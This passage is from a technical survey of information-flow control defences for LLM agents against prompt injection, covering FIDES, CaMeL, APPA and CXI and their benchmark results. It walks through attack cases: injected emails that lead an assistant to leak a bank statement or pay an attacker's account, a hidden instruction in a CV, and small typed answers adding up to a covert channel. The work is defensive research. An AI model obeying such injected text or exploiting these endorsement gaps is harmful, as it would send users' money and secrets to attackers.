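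Robustness makes a reviewer's work easier, because a reviewer who has checked what the system releases when nobody attacks it doesn't have to consider every possible attack. But a robust system can still release information that it shouldn't. For example, a program that always publishes the payroll is robust, because attackers have no influence over what it releases. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that robustness is not a complete answer to whether a release is secure.

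For agents, Kolluri and colleagues express the idea as a rule for tools that send data d to a set of recipients R:

allow the call if it is trusted, or if R ⊆ readers(d)

Microsoft's sample policy for Teams follows the same rule, except that the decision goes to a human when both checks fail. Kolluri and colleagues' design always requires a trusted call for tools with other consequences, such as payments.

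Costa and colleagues let a trusted call send data to people outside the data's reader set, arguing that such releases "can be assumed to be intentional". That assumption is generous, since they also note that models misread users' intentions even when all the data is trusted.

The rule also makes confidentiality depend on every endorsement, even though endorsements are exceptions written for integrity. Suppose the assistant endorses a whole email that contains an injection. The context stays trusted after the model reads the email, so the rule does not require the recipients to be permitted readers. The injected text can then make the assistant send a bank statement to a stranger.

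### Endorsing what the sender could not have known

Strict robustness rules out too many useful programs, so Myers and colleagues also define a weaker version in which a program can endorse untrusted data and let it influence a release. A password checker needs this, because an untrusted person supplies the guess that determines the answer. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, showed that such endorsements can themselves be unsafe if the data contains secrets. Their example is a sealed-bid auction:

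1. Alice sends the auctioneer a bid that neither bidder can read until both agree to release it.
2. The auctioneer endorses Alice's bid, so that she cannot change it alone, and broadcasts it still sealed.
3. Bob creates a bid equal to Alice's bid plus one, without being able to read either number.
4. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid.
5. The auctioneer declassifies both bids, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin.

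Older type systems accept every step. Both bids are trusted by the time the auctioneer releases them, so the release passes the checks for robust declassification. The mistake is endorsing Bob's bid, which contains information that Bob could not have seen.

Cecchetti and colleagues therefore require transparent endorsement, which allows a program to endorse data only if whoever supplied the data could have read its contents. Together with robust declassification, this gives nonmalleable information flow. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into another with a related meaning.

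A similar problem could arise in an agent if a quarantined model read both an attacker's email and the user's bank statement. Injected text could make the model's answer depend on the balance, which the attacker has never seen. Transparent endorsement would forbid the system from treating that answer as trusted.

The condition would not repair the format rule. An attacker knows the account number in their own false invoice, so if the label lists the sender among the readers, the endorsement is transparent and the condition allows it. If the label only marks the email secret, as in the table above, the condition rejects the false number but also rejects the print shop's genuine one.

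### What a reviewer still has to check

Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, define all these conditions in one way, using an idea from cryptography. They compare a real attacker with an "ideal" attacker who has fewer abilities. A program p is secure if every real attacker A could achieve the same result as some ideal attacker B:

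for every A there is a B such that ⟦p | A⟧ ≈ ⟦p | B⟧

The expression ⟦p | A⟧ stands for the program's trusted outputs and whatever the attacker reveals from what it has learned. The real attacker can read public data and change untrusted data at any point in the run. It can even alter data that it cannot read, as Bob did in the auction. Each security condition corresponds to a different ideal attacker:

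| Condition | May the ideal attacker change untrusted data? | May it read public data? |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | No | No |
| Robust declassification | No | Yes |
| Transparent endorsement | Only by supplying its own values | No |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Only by supplying its own values | Yes |

These definitions depend on what a program does, not on how it is written. If the auction program always returned zero, Bob's trick would achieve nothing. Cecchetti and colleagues' original definition would still reject the program because of its endorsements, but the new definition would accept it.

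Kanniwadi and Myers also prove that if a program passes their type checker, every attack on it is equivalent to one by an attacker who acts only at the exceptions. Such an attacker can only supply a value to an endorsement or read the result of a declassification. The result supports programmers' common practice of checking a type-correct program's security by reading only its exceptions. Kanniwadi and Myers verified the proof with the proof assistant Rocq.

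So under the format rule, the weaker attacker can still supply the account number. The theorem helps the reviewer find the right line of code, but the reviewer still has to notice that the check there is inadequate. The theorem also applies to a small programming language in which a type checker examines labels before the program runs. Most agent systems track labels while the program runs, so they need their own proofs.

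Such proofs are easy to get wrong. *Assuming You Knew* (Naumann, 2026) revisits a theory of permitted releases that Naumann and a co-author published in 2018 with a significant flaw in the main proof. They announced a correction at the conference. Naumann later checked the corrected version in Rocq, with help from an AI coding assistant, and found that the main idea was sound but some details were still wrong.

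### Endorsement in the LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues provide machine-checked proofs for a language in which agents can generate and run code. Its construct for exceptions is endorse t v, where t is the target label and v is the value. The result has the label

pc ⊔ (integrity of t, confidentiality of v)

The label pc, short for "program counter", records what has influenced the program's decision to reach this point. Suppose a program that derives only from the user's request endorses the account number, with (trusted, public) as the target. The label becomes

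(trusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (trusted, secret)

The number remains secret, although the target says public, because the confidentiality half always comes from the value. If untrusted data influenced the decision to run the endorsement, the result is instead

(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret)

and the endorsement has achieved nothing. This protects agents that run code written by a model. The interpreter runs the code with the label of the conversation that produced it. If an injected email leads a model to write an endorsement into its code, that endorsement has no effect.

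The same protection prevents a developer from writing the format rule in the obvious way. If the program checks the untrusted number's format and then endorses the number inside the resulting branch, that branch runs with an untrusted pc and the endorsement does nothing. Garby and colleagues show a similar check that works, in which the program endorses the number first, tests the trusted copy and returns that copy only if it passes. A format rule written in this order would again let the attacker's number through. The developer has to make the exception explicit in this language, but can still choose a bad test.

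The protection can also fail when endorsements form a chain. If one endorsement has marked an attacker's text as trusted, and a model then writes code in response to that text, the code runs in a trusted context and its own endorsements take effect. Garby and colleagues propose that model-generated code use a version of `endorse` that stamps each value it endorses and refuses any value already stamped. They have not yet formally described what this version guarantees.

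### What the theorem protects

Garby and colleagues' guarantee that no endorsement can leak secrets rests on a theorem they call insulated noninterference. The theorem concerns an observer who sees only public results and ignores integrity labels. It applies to every program in the language and, like their basic noninterference result, lets secrets affect only whether the program finishes.

Because a language model's replies vary, the theorem compares probabilities. Take two runs that differ only in their secrets, and let μ and ν give the probability of each result that the observer could see. The probabilities may add up to less than one, since a run might never finish. The theorem guarantees that μ and ν are compatible, meaning that some ω exists with

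μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every result, where the probabilities in ω add up to at most one

If the program always finishes, μ and ν each add up to one, so both equal ω and the observer learns nothing. Otherwise, the statistical distance between μ and ν is at most the average of the two probabilities that the program doesn't finish.

To find ω, the proof uses an altered version of the program that skips any computation that depends on a secret and substitutes a dummy value. This version behaves identically for both sets of secrets and produces each visible result at least as often as the original. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. It covers the interpreter that runs their agents, so the tracking errors they found in CaMeL cannot occur in that interpreter.

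The bank statement described earlier can leak without violating the guarantee. Insulated noninterference covers programs that relax only integrity, and the same proof could cover programs that relax only confidentiality, but it offers no protection when one kind of exception triggers the other. This can happen when a tool is allowed to send secrets to anyone if the call is trusted, because that rule uses an integrity label to justify a declassification.

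It also leaves integrity open to attack. In Garby and colleagues' agent, a trusted model writes a plan (a program for carrying out the user's request) before it sees any untrusted data. If the plan contains no endorsements, even a fully compromised model cannot get past the checks in the tools, provided the developer has labelled the sources correctly and put the checks in the right places. But if the plan endorses untrusted data, that data gets past the checks, and nothing in the basic language stops a model from endorsing too freely. The only two attacks that succeeded against their test agent relied on such endorsements.

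Garby and colleagues argue that the justification for endorsing an account number must come from the user. Someone who asks an agent to pay the bill in a particular file has chosen to trust that file, and the endorsement records that choice. The argument is weaker for an inbox. The user asked the assistant to pay the print shop, but anyone can send a message pretending to be the shop. The request justifies endorsing the account number only if something else, such as the supplier register or a verified signature, connects that number to the shop.

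## The case for designing agents that need few rules

Every declassification rule can be wrong, so some researchers try to build agents that need fewer of them. If the model that plans the work never reads an untrusted email, the email cannot make the model's later decisions untrusted, and nobody has to write a rule to make them trusted again. When the model needs to learn something from the email, the system can give it a yes or no instead of the email's text.

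This removes many exceptions, but an exception is still needed when an untrusted value itself has to reach a sink, as the print shop's account number does.

### Hiding untrusted data from the planner

FIDES, the design behind Microsoft's labelling feature, shows how this works in detail. Its planner is the program that keeps the conversation, queries the main model and passes on the tool calls the model proposes. With the invoice, it would go through these steps:

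1. The main model asks for the inbox. The tool returns each message as a set of fields, each with its own label.
2. The planner compares each field's label with the conversation's label, which is (trusted, public). If the field may flow there, the model sees it. The message body is (untrusted, secret), so the planner stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0.body`.
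3. The main model calls a tool named `query_llm`, which is the quarantined model, and asks it for the account number in that variable. The planner stores the answer in a second variable, also labelled (untrusted, secret).
4. The main model proposes a payment of £420 and gives the second variable's name as the account.
5. The planner replaces the name with the stored number and its label, and the system checks the policy before running the payment tool.

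The conversation's label stays (trusted, public). The rent payment that label creep would have blocked goes through without an exception, because everything in the payment came from the user.

The invoice payment still depends on what the payment tool checks, because the call is trusted but its account argument is not. Costa and colleagues note that the policies in their evaluation do not check tool arguments. For a payment tool, leaving arguments unchecked amounts to endorsing any account number it receives.

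The idea of keeping raw text away from the main model comes from Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern. FIDES, by contrast, hides only the data that would raise the conversation's label, so the model can still read a trusted calendar entry directly.

How far hiding can go depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of actions solves it whatever the data turns out to be. If S(d) is the set of action sequences that solve the task when the stored data is d, this means

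⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d

Forwarding the top three emails to a colleague is data independent, since the planner can pass them along by name. Summarising them first with the quarantined model is also data independent. Checking the emails for a meeting request and booking any meeting requested is data dependent, because the right actions depend on what the emails say. By their count, data-dependent tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but about 43% of its banking and chat tasks.

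For a data-dependent task, the planner has to reveal some of the hidden data. FIDES has an `inspect` tool that puts a variable's contents into the conversation, which then takes on the variable's label. Inspecting a whole email would undo the hiding, so the planner can instead ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and inspect only the answer. Constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a given format, ensures that the answer is a yes or a no.

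FIDES records the format in the label, which becomes a pair (ℓ, μ) of an ordinary label ℓ and an output type μ. The types have an order of their own, by how much information they can hold:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string

Here bool is a true-or-false value, enum is a choice from a fixed list, and string is free text. A policy can then allow an untrusted bool, but not an untrusted string, to influence a consequential action.

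### How much a small answer can carry

The argument for small types is arithmetical. An answer chosen from n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits. If the planner asks k such questions, there are nᵏ possible sequences of answers, so together they carry at most

log₂(nᵏ) = k · log₂ n bits

This holds even if each question depends on the earlier answers.

| Answer | Possible values | Bits per use, at most | Bits in 20 uses, at most |
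|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| One of three named tasks | 3 | 1.6 | 31.7 |
| A score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 | 69.2 |
| An eight-digit account number | 100,000,000 | 26.6 | 531.5 |
| Free text of any length | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The factor k matters because the information in small answers adds up. Twenty-seven yes-or-no answers are enough to specify any eight-digit account number. The type label does not record this total, because joining a label with itself in any lattice gives the same label. A conversation that has taken in 27 untrusted bools therefore still has the type bool, and a designer who wants to limit the total has to count the questions separately. The same applies to secrets, as in the leak Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's retry loop.

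Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built agents around the same idea in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their quarantined model may pass only integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to the privileged model. The application's designer picks the types and vets every string on the list. Jacob and colleagues also cap the length of arrays, since an attacker could otherwise encode a message as a long series of harmless-looking values. An unbounded integer has the same weakness in principle, because it can hold any number of bits.

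Their shopping agent can use product reviews, any of which could contain an injection. A conventional agent reads the reviews directly, while standard isolation would prevent it from using them at all. In their design, the quarantined model turns each review into two integers, one of which rates from 0 to 10 how strongly the review supports the product. They built similar agents for scheduling meetings and fixing bugs, and report that the attack success rate fell to zero in all three while the agents remained useful.

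### One bit can approve a payment

Suppose the assistant uses the quarantined model to check whether an email contains a genuine invoice from the print shop, and pays if the answer is yes. An attacker who sends a convincing imitation needs only that one-bit answer to get paid, and doesn't have to hijack the main model, because the planner already contains a branch that pays.

A policy that accepts the answer is therefore still a declassification rule, and Costa and colleagues describe it as an escape hatch for declassification or endorsement. Someone has to decide which question the answer settles and which tools may depend on it. Jacob and colleagues exclude the invoice attack from their threat model. They count an attack as prompt injection only if it changes the agent's task, which leaves out false inputs that mislead an agent still working on the right task. By that definition, a shop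 that fills its own page with fake praise has not committed prompt injection, although it has changed what the agent buys.

Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions are hard to audit. When a small untrusted value passes a check during a run, an auditor cannot tell from the record whether the designer intended that release or whether something leaked through the same exception.

Still, small types make the rule much easier to judge. A reviewer can list the n possible answers, which would be impossible with free text, and ask whether it would be acceptable for an attacker to choose each one. For the meeting request, the worst result of a false yes is an unwanted calendar entry, provided that the meeting's details are also harmless. Costa and colleagues also suggest letting the quarantined model choose between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email.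 That choice carries only 0.6 bits more than a yes or no, but one of its branches may send the user's mail to someone else. The number of bits limits how many outcomes the reviewer must consider, but not how harmful they can be.

### What FIDES achieved in 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both long since overtaken. They compared it with a basic planner that shows the model everything. These are the percentages of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked:

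| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, without policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the checks on, hiding data in variables recovered part of the lost work in three of the four settings, and FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the basic planner. The exception was travel, where the policies permitted many tools even in untrusted contexts, so the checks didn't lower the basic planner's score. GPT-4o also often mishandled the variables there. With o1, FIDES's average advantage grew to 16 points and its travel score rose from 41% to 68%, so some of the loss in completed tasks came from the models of the time and not from the design.

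Hiding data in variables did not stop the attacks on its own. With the checks off, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES, because nothing prevented the model from inspecting a poisoned variable and continuing. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, after Costa and colleagues manually reviewed the benchmark's results and removed the incorrect ones.

The zero is less impressive than it looks because of how they assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it. This gives a clean comparison between planners, but a developer labeling a real inbox doesn't know which attacks are coming. They also left constrained decoding out of the evaluation because they found that most of the tasks didn't need it. The results therefore support selective hiding and policy checks but provide no evidence about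 typed labels.

### Dropping the labels of unused inputs

Hiding keeps untrusted text out of the conversation. Another approach lets the text in and removes its label afterwards if the text made no difference to the output. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this permissive label propagation. In one example, a user asks how many people live in New York City, and a web search returns a trusted page that says 8.4 million and an untrusted page that says around 8 million. The usual join of the two pages' labels makes the answer untrusted, although the trusted page was enough to answer the question.

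Their system works as follows:

1. It runs the model on the prompt x and all the documents C, and gets an answer y.
2. For each less restrictive label L′, it keeps only the documents whose labels may flow to L′. Call these C′.
3. It measures how well C′ alone accounts for the answer, and keeps L′ as a candidate if

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ

4. It picks one of the candidates, runs the model again on C′ alone, and returns the new answer with the label L′.

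U is a score for how predictable the model finds the answer given those documents, and λ is the loss the designer will tolerate.

The last step makes the method safe because the system discards the first answer, and the model that writes the second never sees the dropped documents. Estimates of influence can be wrong, and an attacker may try to manipulate them. A bad estimate can make the answer worse, but it cannot put an attacker's words into it. Nobody has to endorse anything, so the method reduces the number of rules. The untrusted documents still help determine which label the answer receives, so an attacker can obstruct the agent by adding distracting text that stops the system from finding a better label.

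Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2, an open model from 2023. In 20 short agent conversations where a better label was possible, the system found it in 17 with the smaller version of the model and 19 with the larger. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in 9 with the smaller version and 16 with the larger. On a harder set of questions about pairs of news articles, the system found the better label in about 57% of the cases where one existed with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. The number of extra model calls can grow quickly when there are many incomparable labels, but with just trusted and untrusted, the system has only one smaller set of documents to try.

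Like other more precise ways of tracking influence, the method would clear the rent payment but not the invoice payment. If the supplier register were among the documents and contained the same number as the email, the system could drop the email and return a trusted answer. Siddiqui and colleagues regard this as a natural form of endorsement, in which a trusted source corroborates an untrusted one by containing the same information.

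More recent work replaces the yes-or-no test of influence with a quantity. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label propagation through language models an open problem and suggests labels that record how much information an output carries about each input. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, estimate that amount in bits. Their method asks how far the model's output would move if the numerical representation of a passage changed slightly. It treats the model near the actual prompt as a noisy channel with capacity

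½ log₂ det(I + τAAᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, A describes how strongly the output responds to the passage, and τ sets the size of the changes. In their example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction contributes 82 bits to the agent's recommendation and the employer's own hiring criteria only 27.

Štorek and colleagues checked in Lean that the estimate does not understate the flow for small changes around a given prompt. An attacker who rewrites an email makes a larger change, which the proof does not cover, so a low score does not guarantee that the flow is small. On three agent benchmarks, the method caught nearly all the harmful flows but also flagged harmless ones. Štorek and colleagues got their best results by passing the flagged text to a small language model that decides whether to let it through,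 which makes that model a declassifier. The threshold for flagging is also a rule, and it would be hard to set because an honest account number on the invoice must influence the payment just as strongly as a thief's.

### Dividing the work among agents

A designer can also keep labels apart by giving tasks to separate agents. One agent could read the mail while another, which never sees it, pays the rent. Gregory and colleagues measured how much systems like this can do without declassification.

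Their simulation contains no language model. Each task is a random set of 20 tool calls, some of which need the results of others, and most of the experiments use 1,000 such tasks. The simulator distributes the calls among five agents and marks some of them as sensitive. An agent that handles sensitive data, even just to pass it on, stays sensitive for the rest of the task. The agents are connected in a ring, a star, a hierarchy, a full mesh or one of five random networks. The measure of lost utility is

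sensitive tool calls / all tool calls

where a call counts as sensitive if it introduces sensitive data or runs after its agent has been exposed to some.

Denser networks, meaning those with a larger share of the possible direct links between agents, lost less utility. The rank correlation between density and utility loss was −0.96. With a direct link, data does not pass through other agents and raise their labels. Using more agents also reduced the loss, as did concentrating the sensitive tools in a few of them. But the number of links that someone must monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents.

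Gregory and colleagues also built an ideal network for each task, with direct links only where one agent needs another's result. Even these networks lost utility, because a tool call that needs a sensitive result becomes sensitive no matter how the result arrives. Rearranging the agents can't remove that dependence. For example, the account number still has to get from the mail-reading agent to the payment agent, however far apart the designer places them.

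The correlation of −0.96 is less precise than it sounds because it compares only nine networks. The measure of loss is also a proxy that counts calls made in a sensitive state, many of which a real policy would allow, and does not measure whether tasks got done. Gregory and colleagues leave tests with real agents to future work. The finding about the ideal network is more solid than the numbers because it follows almost directly from how labels combine.

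### The cost of making no exceptions

Benchmarks with real models better show what happens when a system enforces its labels strictly. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies on and off. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, did the same on the 21 chat tasks for CaMeL and for their own system. In that system, the model writes Haskell programs and an existing library enforces the labels. Garby and colleagues quote figures for it under the name TypeGuard. The current version of *Language-Based Agent Control* calls it ELBA and gives results for four newer models.

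| System and tasks | Model | Completed, policies off | Completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, 48 banking runs | GPT-5.2 | 32 | 18 |
| CaMeL, 48 banking runs | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 | 18 |
| TypeGuard, 21 chat tasks | As quoted by Garby and colleagues | 15 | 8 |
| ELBA, 21 chat tasks | Four models | 14 to 18 | 8 to 10 |
| CaMeL, 21 chat tasks | Four models | 13 to 17 | 4 to 6 |

In every row, enforcement reduced the number of completed tasks by between about two fifths and three quarters. The samples are small, with only 16 different banking tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for CaMeL's 18 runs is about 11% to 64%. But the drop appears in both systems and with every model, including Zhou and colleagues' newer ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may also rule out legitimate behaviour.

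ELBA's lead over CaMeL with policies enabled suggests that design does make a difference. According to Zhou and colleagues, CaMeL generates its whole program before reading any data, which makes data-dependent tasks hard. ELBA can start a second agent to process untrusted data and receive its answer as a sealed, labelled value, much like a variable in FIDES. Unlike a quarantined model, this second agent can call any tool that its label permits. The extra model calls made ELBA about three times as slow as CaMeL.

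The security benefit of the policies is hard to see in the ordinary benchmark, where both systems resisted all 105 combinations of task and attack even with policies off. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by altering ELBA so that any agent that read an injected instruction received that instruction as its task. Up to 42% of the attacks then succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. However, the policies also reduced the share of tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

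Missing exceptions don't explain the whole drop. Garby and colleagues also tested their own agent, Randori, which always enforces its labels but implements only some of CaMeL's policies. Without the ability to endorse data, Randori completed 26 banking runs instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5, and 30 instead of 36 with another model, Qwen3.7-plus. It still did better than CaMeL with policies on. The choice of policies, and how well the model works under them, seem to matter at least as much as the exceptions.

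Randori's failures suggest that some tasks need endorsement however the agent is designed. Three of the banking tasks require the agent to act on the contents of an untrusted file, such as a bill to pay. Randori could do these tasks when endorsement was allowed. Attacks succeeded in only two of its 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task of this kind, after the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Disallowing endorsement blocks this attack but also prevents the agent from making the legitimate payment.

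## The case for narrow rules written by developers

Some tasks need an endorsement however the agent is designed, so developers must decide how much each endorsement should cover. Several system designers argue that developers should write the exceptions in trusted code that the model cannot change, keep them few and explicit, and limit each one to a single type of value, destination or call. For the invoice, such a rule would allow one account number to be used in one field of one payment.

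*APPA* develops this position in the most detail. Its trusted computing base includes the checking engine, the tool contracts and all registered exceptions, but not the model. The guarantees hold even if an attacker controls every word the model reads, provided the developer wrote the contracts and exceptions correctly.

### Tool contracts and two checks

A tool contract in APPA states the label the developer expects on the tool's results, the events to log when the tool succeeds, and the requirements for calling it. A requirement may set a minimum level of trust, limit recipients to permitted readers, or make the call subject to approval from a named authority. It may also refer to the log. For example, a contract could require a record of legal clearance before the agent emails contract terms, or require that the log contain no earlier payment for the same invoice. Labels alone cannot express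 such rules because they describe data, not the agent's past actions.

Before each call, the engine predicts the label that the conversation would have afterwards. If the current label is L and the contract declares d, the prediction is L ⊔ d, and the engine tests the requirements against that. The prediction matters for tools that read and send in one step. One tool in APPA's own benchmark reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer. Before the call, the conversation contains nothing secret, so a check of L alone would let the email go. With the ledger's label included, the permitted readers are

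{internal, external} ∩ {internal} = {internal}

The lawyer is external, so the engine blocks the call before the tool has read anything.

After a call, the engine checks what the tool actually returned before the model receives it, because a contract can be wrong or out of date. This second check protects only the conversation, since any email sent by the call has already gone out.

The agent also has to agree before a call makes its own conversation more restricted. In one of the paper's examples, reading a customer's ticket would limit the audience to employees, and the agent could then no longer post a public issue on GitHub. It can accept that restriction or look for another way to get what it needs from the ticket.

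When a check fails, APPA gives the agent a list of permitted ways to proceed instead of just an error. A failed label check can clear only through an exception that the developer registered in advance, because reading more data never lowers a label. The engine searches the registered exceptions for a combination that would work.

### Rulings, sanitizers and casts

APPA separates three kinds of exception that other systems often merge.

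| Exception | What it does | What limits it | Possible use for the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority ruling | Lets one exact call proceed and changes no labels | A mandate listing what the authority may approve | A finance officer approves £420 to this account |
| Sanitizer | Computes a replacement value with a new label | Declared input and output labels | Code returns the number as trusted if it matches the supplier register |
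| Cast | Gives a label to data that arrived without one | A ceiling on how favourable the label may be | A classifier labels old invoices from an archive tool that nobody has annotated |

A ruling covers the exact call the engine will run, including every argument. A hijacked model therefore cannot get a payment to a print shop approved and then use that approval to pay someone else, and the approval does not carry over to later calls. A sanitizer is more powerful because its output keeps the new label and can flow further, so the developer must declare in advance which labels it may change and what it may change them to.

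The authority that issues a ruling can be a person, a fixed rule or a second language model. If it is a model, the developer's narrow rule serves as its mandate, which fixes the recipients it may approve and how far it may relax the trust requirement. This limits the damage from a mistaken approval. But the model can still misjudge requests within its mandate, so an attacker who controls the main model can get any release that the mandate allows and the authority approves. *APPA* therefore promises that every exception is authorised and logged, but does not claim noninterference.

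### Child branches with answers of a fixed shape

To read an untrusted email without restricting its own conversation, an APPA agent can start a child branch:

1. The main agent fixes the shape of the answer, such as an eight-digit number, before the child reads anything.
2. The child starts with a copy of the conversation and its label, and reads the email. The child's label rises, but the main agent's does not.
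3. The child submits an answer. The engine checks that it has exactly the agreed shape and discards the rest of the child's work.
4. The main agent receives the value and continues.

The child must inherit the label because it also inherits the conversation. If it started with a clean label, it could send out secrets that the main agent had already read. The permitted shapes resemble the small types described earlier, and exclude free text and unbounded numbers. Unlike a quarantined model, the child can call tools, and discarding it does not undo an email it has sent. The engine records such actions in the log that all branches share, so an agent cannot use a child to pay the same invoice twice.

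The shape check does not establish that an answer is true, so a child that has read an attacker's email can return the attacker's account number. *APPA* states that the returned value stays untrusted unless whoever deploys the system decides to treat it as trusted. A developer who declared every well-formed account number trusted at this point would repeat the faulty format rule. Passing the check also does not make a secret answer public.

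The payment tool's contract blocks the call because the account number is still untrusted. The engine then offers any routes the developer has registered, such as a sanitizer that checks the supplier register or a finance officer's decision on this one payment. If the developer registered no route, the payment to the print shop stays blocked.

In the paper's own example, which is an easier case, an agent uses a child agent to read a public web page. The child returns a ticket number, a severity rating and a component name, which the parent then treats as trusted. An attacker who chose those values could cause a ticket to be misfiled, and many companies would accept that risk.

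### How APPA performed

APPA's designers ran 6,600 episodes, each a single attempt by an agent at a task, with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Of these, 3,600 came from AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks about poisoned memory, hijacked agents and stolen data. The other 3,000 came from Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks that the designers built. Half the episodes added a "chaos" prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions embedded in data. Programs scored the results by checking which files and messages the agent had produced, with no language model as judge.

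APPA guarded 1,320 of the episodes, and no attack succeeded in any of them. Depending on the model, benchmark and prompt, the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks. On Bench-Corp, the results were:

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| APPA | 87–91% | 0% |
| APPA, open control | 88–93% | 30–38% |
| FIDES, label checks | 36–45% | 26–35% |
| FIDES, label checks, hiding and quarantine | 36–46% | 27–35% |
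| FIDES, open control | 87–94% | 26–45% |

The open controls ran without the guarding policies to confirm that the attacks could work. APPA's protection reduced task completion very little on these tasks. On AgentThreatBench, the guarded agents completed 14 to 28 percentage points fewer tasks than the same models without protection. Part of that gap arose because the benchmark looked for an exact phrase in three memory tasks, so correct answers in the narrow permitted format usually failed.

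No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes, but they repeat only 44 tasks, so this is weaker evidence than 1,320 independent trials would be. With 95% confidence, zero successes in 1,320 independent trials would rule out attack success rates above about 0.2%, while zero in 44 would rule out only rates above about 7%.

The designers also tested APPA with parts removed, using Luna on Bench-Corp. The full system had completed 88% of the tasks in an earlier run. APPA completed 56.5% without child branches, and 35% when the engine blocked calls without offering a plan for resolving the block. No attack succeeded in either case. Strict checks were therefore enough to stop these attacks, and the developer's registered exceptions made the agent useful.

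### Policies written by a competitor

The poor results in the FIDES rows mostly reflect the policies, which APPA's designers wrote using the mechanisms documented in Microsoft's Agent Framework. The policies stopped more than half of the legitimate work, yet attacks succeeded about as often as in the open control. *APPA* attributes this to constraints that the policies did not encode, such as exact recipients, the order of steps, approval by an outside authority and limits on repeating an action.

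A FIDES expert might have closed some of these gaps. The original FIDES design (Costa et al.) can list the permitted readers of each piece of data, which should help with rules about recipients. Rules about order and repetition would probably need extra code because they depend on the agent's history. The comparison doesn't show how well either expert could do, and the paper limits its conclusions to the configurations tested.

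The choice of tasks favours APPA too. Its designers describe Bench-Corp as "co-designed" with the system, and many tasks exercise one particular APPA mechanism. In one, the user asks the agent to email a release announcement to one department and then a copy to an archive, but company policy allows only one such email. An agent that sends both breaks the policy without having been attacked. If the benchmark counts this as a successful attack, as its scoring rules suggest, that would help explain why Luna had a 31% attack success rate in APPA's open control even though it followed none of the injections in 160 unprotected AgentDojo episodes.

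AgentThreatBench gives a fairer comparison because others designed its tasks. On this benchmark, FIDES had attack success rates of at most 3.3% with the ordinary prompt and between 5% and 30.8% with the chaos prompt. With DeepSeek, it completed more tasks than APPA. That advantage came entirely from the memory tasks, where the label-checking FIDES policy did not check the path from the agent's memory to the user. The same omission let 103 of 150 memory attacks through under the chaos prompt.

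The effect of a missing rule is clearest in a small side test, where the agent had to deliver some records to people entitled to them and withhold others. Both FIDES policies blocked all 30 unauthorised deliveries, but they also blocked all 30 authorised ones because neither policy tied each record to its own recipients. APPA also blocked all 30 unauthorised deliveries, but it completed 24 of the authorised ones.

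The comparison is therefore better evidence about the people who write policies than about the systems. The same people wrote every policy, and they knew APPA and its tasks best. A company adopting APPA would be writing rules for someone else's system, which is closer to the position they were in with FIDES.

### Releases for one field

Santos-Grueiro's CXI, which releases a checked value into a single field of an action, requires the developer to plan each type of release in advance. The developer specifies where its input may come from, which fields may receive the value, and which bad values the validator must reject in tests. With W for text an attacker could have influenced, X for a protected field and D for a typed release, the rule is

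W ↛ X unless W → D → X

where D must name X as its destination. In the invoice assistant, a release of type "supplier account" could fill only the account field of the payment tool.

Text that the agent only needs to copy, such as a note from the invoice that belongs in a comment, requires no release. The agent copies it as opaque data with no authority, and any other agent that later reads the comment must treat the note as untrusted.

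Santos-Grueiro compared CXI with checking only that a tool call has the right structure. Across 192 prepared cases, structure checks accepted every legitimate action but also let an unauthorised one through in every case. CXI accepted every legitimate action and stopped every unauthorised one. On a separate set of 20 attacks, a version without the field checks stopped 8, a version with field permissions but no one-time permission for the call stopped 10, and the full system stopped all 20. Santos-Grueiro wrote the cases to exercise these failures, so the results show that each limit blocks something the others miss, but not how common such attacks would be.

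### Releases for one call

*Agent libOS* narrows exceptions along a different line, by letting a person release a secret for one call only. The check on outgoing data is roughly

(the sink is cleared for the data, or an unused release covers this exact call) and the data's integrity meets the call's minimum

Each release also specifies the versions of the source files and a deadline. If a file changes between approval and sending, the release no longer applies. The agent cannot pass the release to another agent. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the message was sent, the system treats the release as used and does not retry, since a retry might send the secret twice.

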